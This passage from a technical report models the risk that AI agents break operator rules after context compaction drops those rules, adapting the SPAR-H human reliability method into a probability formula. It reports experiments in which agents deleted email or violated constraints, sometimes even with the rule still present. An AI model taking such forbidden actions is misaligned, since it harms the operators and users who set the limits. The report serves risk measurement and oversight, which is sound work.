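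It is still unclear how much each cause contributes to rule-breaking at realistic lengths. One could test this by repeating Chen's comparison with a history of 100,000 tokens or more, giving several current models the full history, a summary without the rule, and the same summary with the rule restored. If violations stayed near zero with the full history, compaction would be the cause of nearly all the rule-breaking. If violations were already common with the full history, operators would need to keep the context short as well as keep the rule in it.

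## Putting the setting into a quantitative risk model

A quantitative risk model estimates the probability of an accident by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it. If compaction settings cause failures of their own, such a model needs a term for those settings. Engineers already have a standard method of accounting for the working conditions of human operators, so it makes sense to try that first.

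### Performance-shaping factors in SPAR-H

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make errors in places such as nuclear control rooms. Performance-shaping factors are working conditions that raise or lower the probability of an error. SPAR-H, one of the simpler methods, has eight of these factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 2005, in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*.

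The analyst starts with a nominal error probability, P₀, which is 0.01 for a diagnosis (working out what is happening) and 0.001 for an action. Each factor has several levels, and each level has a multiplier. Normal conditions have a multiplier of 1. Extreme stress has a multiplier of 5, and having no procedure at all has a multiplier of 50. If M is the product of all eight multipliers, the error probability is

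P = P₀ × M

Several bad conditions together can push this above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Suppose an operator has to diagnose a very complex fault (5) under extreme stress (5) with a poor procedure (5). Then M is 125, and P comes out at 1.25. When three or more factors are worse than normal, SPAR-H therefore uses a corrected formula:

P = P₀M / (P₀(M − 1) + 1)

In the example this gives 1.25 / 2.24, or 56%. The correction multiplies the odds instead of the probability. The nominal odds of an error are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 125 gives 125 to 99, or a probability of 56%.

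*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a later method developed by the commission's staff. The method treats an error as a breakdown in a mental function, such as detecting a signal or making a decision, and the working conditions affect each function.

No published risk model for AI agents seems to include a term for compaction, although companies may have unpublished models that do. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) comes close because it combines human reliability analysis with language-model agents. It describes a system that advises operators in a nuclear control room. The system estimates the probability that the operator will make an error, and when the risk passes a threshold, it requires human approval before anything happens. It has no equivalent estimate for what the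 agent itself might forget.

### Why a multiplier fits badly

The simplest way to include compaction would be to add it as a ninth factor with its own multiplier, but this fails when the violation rate without compaction is zero, as it often is. No agent in the inbox experiment deleted email before compaction, and no model in Chen's benchmark broke a rule that it could still read in the uncompacted history. An analyst would estimate the multiplier by dividing the violation rate after compaction by the rate without it, which is impossible when the rate without it is zero. Even if the analyst chose a multiplier some other way, applying it to a baseline of zero would still give zero.

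The analyst could replace the zero with the highest baseline consistent with the data. That is about 14% for the inbox experiment, which makes the multiplier about 2, and about 1.6% for Chen's benchmark, which makes it about 19. Both multipliers are minimums, since the true baseline could be far lower. Using a nominal value from SPAR-H doesn't help either. Its value for actions is 0.001, so even its largest multiplier, 50, would give only 5%, compared with the 30% observed in both experiments.

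The other problem is that a multiplier describes a condition that affects the whole task. When analysts apply SPAR-H's factor for procedures, they know beforehand whether the operator will have a written procedure and pick the level to match. Compaction removes a rule from only some sessions, and nobody knows which until it happens. In the inbox experiment, agents deleted email in 37% of the sessions that had lost the rule and 8% of those that had kept it. A single multiplier that reproduced the 30% average would understate the risk in the first group and overstate it in the second.

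Unlike stress, the loss of a rule can also be observed directly, because in most scaffolds someone can open the compacted context and check whether the rule is there. Xiao and colleagues criticise SPAR-H's fixed multipliers because an operator's workload changes from minute to minute, so they recalculate the risk as the work goes on. A scaffold could similarly recalculate an agent's risk by checking the context after each compaction.

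### A formula with two branches

Risk analysts usually model an uncertain event with a branching diagram that gives each outcome a probability. The formula below does this for a rule that compaction may remove. It is an illustration and doesn't come from a published source.

R = o[sq + (1 − s)r]

- R is the probability that the agent breaks the rule in the stretch of work after a compaction.
- o is the probability that an occasion to break it arises.
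- s is the probability that the rule is absent from the context.
- q is the probability of a violation if the occasion arises and the rule is absent.
- r is the same probability if the rule is present.

In the inbox experiment, the task was to pick out emails to delete, so the agent had an occasion to delete email in every session, and o can be set to 1. The summary omitted the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, so s is 0.75. The agent deleted email in 28 of those 75 sessions, so q is about 0.37, and in 2 of the other 25, so r is 0.08.

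R = 0.75 × 28/75 + 0.25 × 2/25 = 0.28 + 0.02 = 0.30

The result has to match the 30% that Wang and colleagues observed, because the inputs come from the same sessions. The formula becomes useful when an input changes. Suppose the operator adds the separate constraint list from the same paper, which kept slightly over 90% of constraints in tests on other histories. With s at 0.10, R falls to 0.037 + 0.072, or about 11%. Most of the remaining risk comes from sessions in which the agent has the rule but breaks it.

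The experiment gives a rough check on the formula. When the researchers restated the rule in every session, s was effectively zero, so the formula predicts a violation rate equal to r, or 8%, but they observed 13%. The gap may be due to chance, since the estimate of r comes from only 25 sessions. But if the summary's wrong description of the task also played a part, r is higher for a restated rule than for one that the summary kept. With r at 13%, the estimated violation rate at 90% retention rises from 11% to 15%. Even perfect retention would leave a violation rate of 8 to 13%, so an operator who needs a lower rate has to add another safeguard, such as an approval check.

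The formula assumes that compaction affects compliance only through whether the rule is present. If so, the share of a rule's effect that survives compaction should equal the share of rules that survive. Wang and colleagues call the first of these effective retention and calculate it from how often a model chose the permitted one of two responses:

effective retention = (c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀)

Here c is the rate after compaction, c₀ is the rate with no rule, and c₁ is the rate with the rule placed just before the question. In the tool-use histories, c averaged 54.4% and c₁ was 98.4%. Across the three kinds of history, c₀ was between 46 and 51%, so effective retention was between about 7 and 16%. The summaries had kept 11.6% of the rules, so the two measures roughly agree. This is a weak test because nearly all the rules were gone, but a large effect from some other source would probably have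 shown up.

#### How uncertain the inputs are

If each of the 20 summaries in the inbox experiment counts as one observation, a rough calculation gives 95% ranges of 53 to 89% for s, 18 to 62% for q, and 1 to 52% for r. R could be anywhere from 15 to 52%. This is the most cautious way to count, because the five continuations from each summary used different messages and sometimes ended differently. Still, r is too uncertain for the experiment to establish how much risk would remain with a perfect summary.

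Generating more summaries would improve these estimates more than generating more continuations from the same summaries. Only five of the 20 summaries kept the rule, and the researchers would need many more that did to estimate r.

### The same formula in other experiments

Three other tests described earlier provide enough counts to fill in most of the formula. The row for real coding sessions covers only constraints that came up again after compaction, so o is 1. In the ProgramBench row, each case is one rule after one compaction. Nobody counted how often an occasion arose, so the violation rates already include o.

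| Test | Rule absent | Violations when absent | Violations when present | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox experiment | 75% | 37% | 8% | 30% |
| Chen's benchmark | 78% | 38% | 0% | 30% |
| Real coding sessions | 15% | 29% | 19% | 20% |
| ProgramBench | 79% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Summaries lose almost the same share of rules in the inbox experiment, Chen's benchmark and ProgramBench, but the overall violation rate is about 60 times lower in ProgramBench. The most likely explanation is that o is lower there. If q were as high in ProgramBench as in the inbox experiment, an occasion would have arisen after only about one compaction in 64. An operator who measured only how often summaries lose rules couldn't tell a 30% risk from a 0.5% one.

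In the real coding sessions, 26 of the 33 violations involved a rule that the summary had kept. If the summaries had kept every rule, and agents had broken the restored ones at the same rate as the others, the overall violation rate would have fallen only from 20% to 19%. The same change would have cut the rate in the inbox experiment from 30% to 8%. An operator should therefore find out which case is closer to their own before trying to improve retention. The benefit of keeping more rules depends on o(q − r), the chance of an occasion times the difference that the rule makes. In the inbox experiment this product is 0.29, so each 10-point gain in retention would prevent violations in about 3% of sessions.

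The coding figures come from few cases, so the true difference between q and r could be much larger. The figures also include feature requirements, which an agent may fail to meet simply because the work is hard.

### More than one compaction

A long task can involve many compactions, so the risk model also needs s at the second, fifth and tenth. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, not whole sessions, so their results can't supply these values. The easiest assumption is that each compaction removes the same fraction *l* of the rules still present. After *n* compactions, the fraction missing is then

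s = 1 − (1 − *l*)ⁿ

In ProgramBench, the summaries Salle and colleagues examined had lost an average of 0.92 of the three rules at the first compaction, so *l* is about 31%. The table compares the prediction with what they found later in the runs.

| Compaction | Rules missing, observed | Rules missing, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 31% | 31% |
| 10th | 64% | 97% |
| 15th | 80% | 99.6% |
| 30th | 88% | over 99.9% |

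The assumption clearly fails for the pooled data. After the first compaction, matching the observed figures requires losses of about 7% per compaction up to the tenth, 11% from the tenth to the fifteenth, and 3% after that. The last figure is the least reliable because, as Salle and colleagues warn, few runs continue past the 28th compaction.

Differences between models could produce this pattern even if each model lost rules at a constant rate. As an invented example, suppose half the summaries come from a low-loss model that loses 3% of its remaining rules at each compaction, and half from a high-loss model that loses 59%. The average loss after the first compaction is 31%. By the tenth, the high-loss model has lost nearly all its rules and the low-loss model has lost 26%, for an average of 63%, which is close to the observed 64%. After a few compactions, the high-loss model has few rules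 left to lose, so it adds little to the average loss.

The real models differ in this way. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing 17% of the rules, those by GPT-5.4 59%, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex 91%. Both OpenAI models dropped more than one of the three rules at their first compaction.

The average also depends on which runs last long enough to reach the late compactions, but this effect works in the opposite direction. Late compactions come mostly from the two OpenAI models, which raises the observed loss late in the runs. In the invented example, the loss by the fifteenth compaction would be only 68% if the careful model still wrote half the summaries by then, but 79% if it wrote just a third, which is close to the 80% observed.

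Within each model, the risk may also differ between the first compaction and later ones. At the first, the summariser has to pick the rule out of a long opening message. If the rule makes it into the summary, it may sit under a heading, where the next summariser can copy it more easily. Testing this would require following each rule through each run, separately for each model. Until someone does that, a risk model should use separate values for each model and for the first compaction. The pooled 31% would be far too low for GPT-5.3-Codex at its first compaction, and probably too high for Opus at any compaction.

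#### The database migration again

For a single model, a constant chance of loss per compaction may still be a reasonable first guess, and we can use it to calculate how the threshold affects risk. The example is again the invented 300-step migration with a rule against touching the billing tables. We assume that each compaction has a 10% chance of removing the rule if it is still there, that one occasion to break the rule arises at a random step, and that q and r are the same as in the inbox experiment.

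| Compaction threshold (tokens) | Compactions | Average share of steps without the rule | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 19 | 56% | 24% |
| 160,000 | 5 | 21% | 14% |
| 380,000 | 2 | 7% | 10% |
| 900,000 | 1 | 0% | 8% |

At the highest setting, the only compaction comes after the last step, so it can't do any harm. The model, its context limit and the task are the same in every row.

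The calculation may overstate the benefit of late compaction because r is fixed at 8% regardless of context length. With a threshold of 900,000 tokens, the rule could be hundreds of thousands of tokens back when the agent needs it. If r rose to 15% at that length, this threshold would perform slightly worse than one of 160,000. The loss per compaction probably wouldn't stay at 10% either, since summaries of longer histories keep fewer constraints. An operator would need to measure both before using the table to choose a setting.

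### Counting the same effect twice

Long tasks involve more compactions, and the default compaction threshold often depends on the context limit. A risk model with separate multipliers for task length, context limit and compaction could therefore count one effect three times. Suppose agents on long tasks have three times the usual odds of breaking a rule, and the whole increase comes from compaction. Comparing long tasks with short ones gives a multiplier of 3, and so does comparing runs with and without compaction. A model that includes both multipliers predicts nine times the usual odds instead of three.

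Human reliability analysis has the same difficulty. Stress can be high because time is short, and multiplying the factors for stress and time then overstates the risk. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) examines this problem in SPAR-H. How best to combine factors remains open enough that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how NRC staff combine them in IDHEAS-ECA.

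With the two-branch formula, an analyst can avoid most of this by giving each condition a specific place:

- Task length affects the number of compactions, and so s. It also affects o, because a longer task offers more occasions to break the rule.
- The compaction threshold affects the number of compactions and how long the context gets between them.
- The context limit sets the highest threshold the operator can choose. It needs no term of its own.
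- The length of the context at the moment the agent acts affects r.

The probability of an occasion has to refer to a fixed amount of work, such as a step or a whole task. If an analyst instead assumes a 5% chance after each compaction, halving the compaction threshold will double the number of occasions in the model, even though the agent does the same work.

Counting compactions is also better than inferring them from task length. With the same 160,000-token threshold, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged one compaction per run and GPT-5.4 averaged 15. These averages cover different sets of tasks, because the researchers didn't run Gemini on PostTrainBench. Salle and colleagues explain that Gemini took about half as many steps as the other models, often stopped early, and received much shorter tool output, with a median of 26 characters compared with 918 for Opus.

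### Using estimates for another model or scaffold

An analyst with no data on a particular agent may want to borrow values from published studies. Taking q and r from the inbox experiment and s from ProgramBench gives an R of 13% for Opus, 25% for GPT-5.4 and 35% for GPT-5.3-Codex. None of these numbers describes a real agent, because q and r came from gpt-oss-120b working in a mailbox and s came from other models writing software. They show, however, that the choice of summariser alone could change R almost threefold.

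Borrowing a value for the effect on task success is just as risky, because the effect varies by model. In the runs by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex's scores declined from about eight compactions onward, while those of Opus and GPT-5.4 didn't. Changing the compaction method also affected only some models.

A much larger study of scaffolds found the same problem, though it didn't test compaction. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models the questions from four safety benchmarks, which cover bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

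- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
- a multi-agent scaffold
- map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for separate model calls and then combines the answers

Gringras registered the plan before running the study, which reduces the scope for picking favourable results afterwards, and scored 60,112 answers.

Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered it by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating a scaffold as equivalent to none.

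The reason for the map-reduce result resembles what happens in compaction. When the scaffold split up the multiple-choice questions, it usually left the answer options out of the prompts for the separate calls, so the models answered as if the questions were open-ended. On otherwise identical questions, switching between multiple choice and open answers changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. The drop of 7.3 points therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models became less safe.

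Scaffold choice accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in the results, compared with 15.1% for benchmark choice. Scaffold settings still belong in a risk model, because the 0.5% is an average over models that moved in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so a single adjustment for map-reduce would be wrong for both. The size of the effect also depends on the task. Gringras cites work by Yin and colleagues on 750 tasks for agents with simulated or physical bodies, in which the agent's design mattered more for safety than the model did.

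Gringras, the study's only author, built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. The result for map-reduce held when Gringras left Opus out, but the contrast with Llama 4 needs an independent replication. Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately and advises against deciding whether to deploy a model based on one combined safety score. Such a score for the four benchmarks had an estimated reliability of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.88.

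Compaction researchers could copy the design by keeping the model and the questions the same, varying the setting, and deciding beforehand how small a difference they will treat as no difference. If violation rates are near 30%, showing that two settings differ by less than two percentage points would take several thousand sessions per setting, whereas the inbox experiment had 100.

### What to record and when to measure again

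An estimate of R is useful later only if the analyst knows which configuration produced it. The table lists what an operator would need to record and which part of the formula each item affects.

| What to record | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Compaction threshold, and the context limit the scaffold assumes | Number of compactions; r, through the length of the context |
| Compaction method, and what stays word for word | s |
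| Summariser, its version and its full prompt | s |
| Where each rule is stored, and whether the scaffold restores it | s |
| Acting model and its version | q and r; also s if the model summarises its own work |
| Tools, permissions and approval checks | o; also whether an attempted violation takes effect |

The record should give the actual settings as well as the scaffold's name. Two operators can run the same scaffold with different thresholds and summarisers, and an update can change the defaults.

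The operator should also save the compacted context after every compaction, alongside the full history. Without these copies, nobody can determine later whether the rule was present when the agent acted, so s can't be separated from q and r. Operators who use OpenAI's encrypted compaction can't read the compacted context. They can measure how often agents break a rule, but they can't attribute the violations to lost rules without a further test, such as restoring the rule and rerunning the same sessions.

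After a change to the scaffold, the parts of the model it affects need new estimates. A new summariser or summary prompt changes s, which is the easiest part to measure because the operator can run saved histories through the new summariser and check which rules remain, without running the agent. With 100 different histories and a retention of about 90%, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The histories should contain the kinds of rules that matter, since an average over all constraints can hide a poor result for prohibitions.

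When the acting model changes, q and r must be measured again by running the agent in a test environment with the rule present and with it removed. If the acting model also writes the summaries, s must be measured again too. When a test produces no violations, the true rate can still be as high as about three divided by the number of independent sessions. Showing that r is below 1% therefore takes about 300 independent sessions without a violation, and repeated continuations from the same few summaries don't count as independent.

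Changing the threshold can affect s and r as well as the number of compactions, because the summariser and the agent then work with histories of a different length. Swapping the model can have the same effect if the threshold is a percentage of the context limit.

Giving the agent a new tool or wider permissions affects o, even though compaction itself does not change. An agent that could only read the billing tables had no occasion to alter them. Once it can write to them, an s that posed no risk before may pose a large one.

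A provider that compacts context on its own servers can change the summariser or its prompt, and the operator may not learn of it. The operator could detect a resulting change in s by running the same saved histories through the service every few weeks, as long as it can read the resulting summaries.
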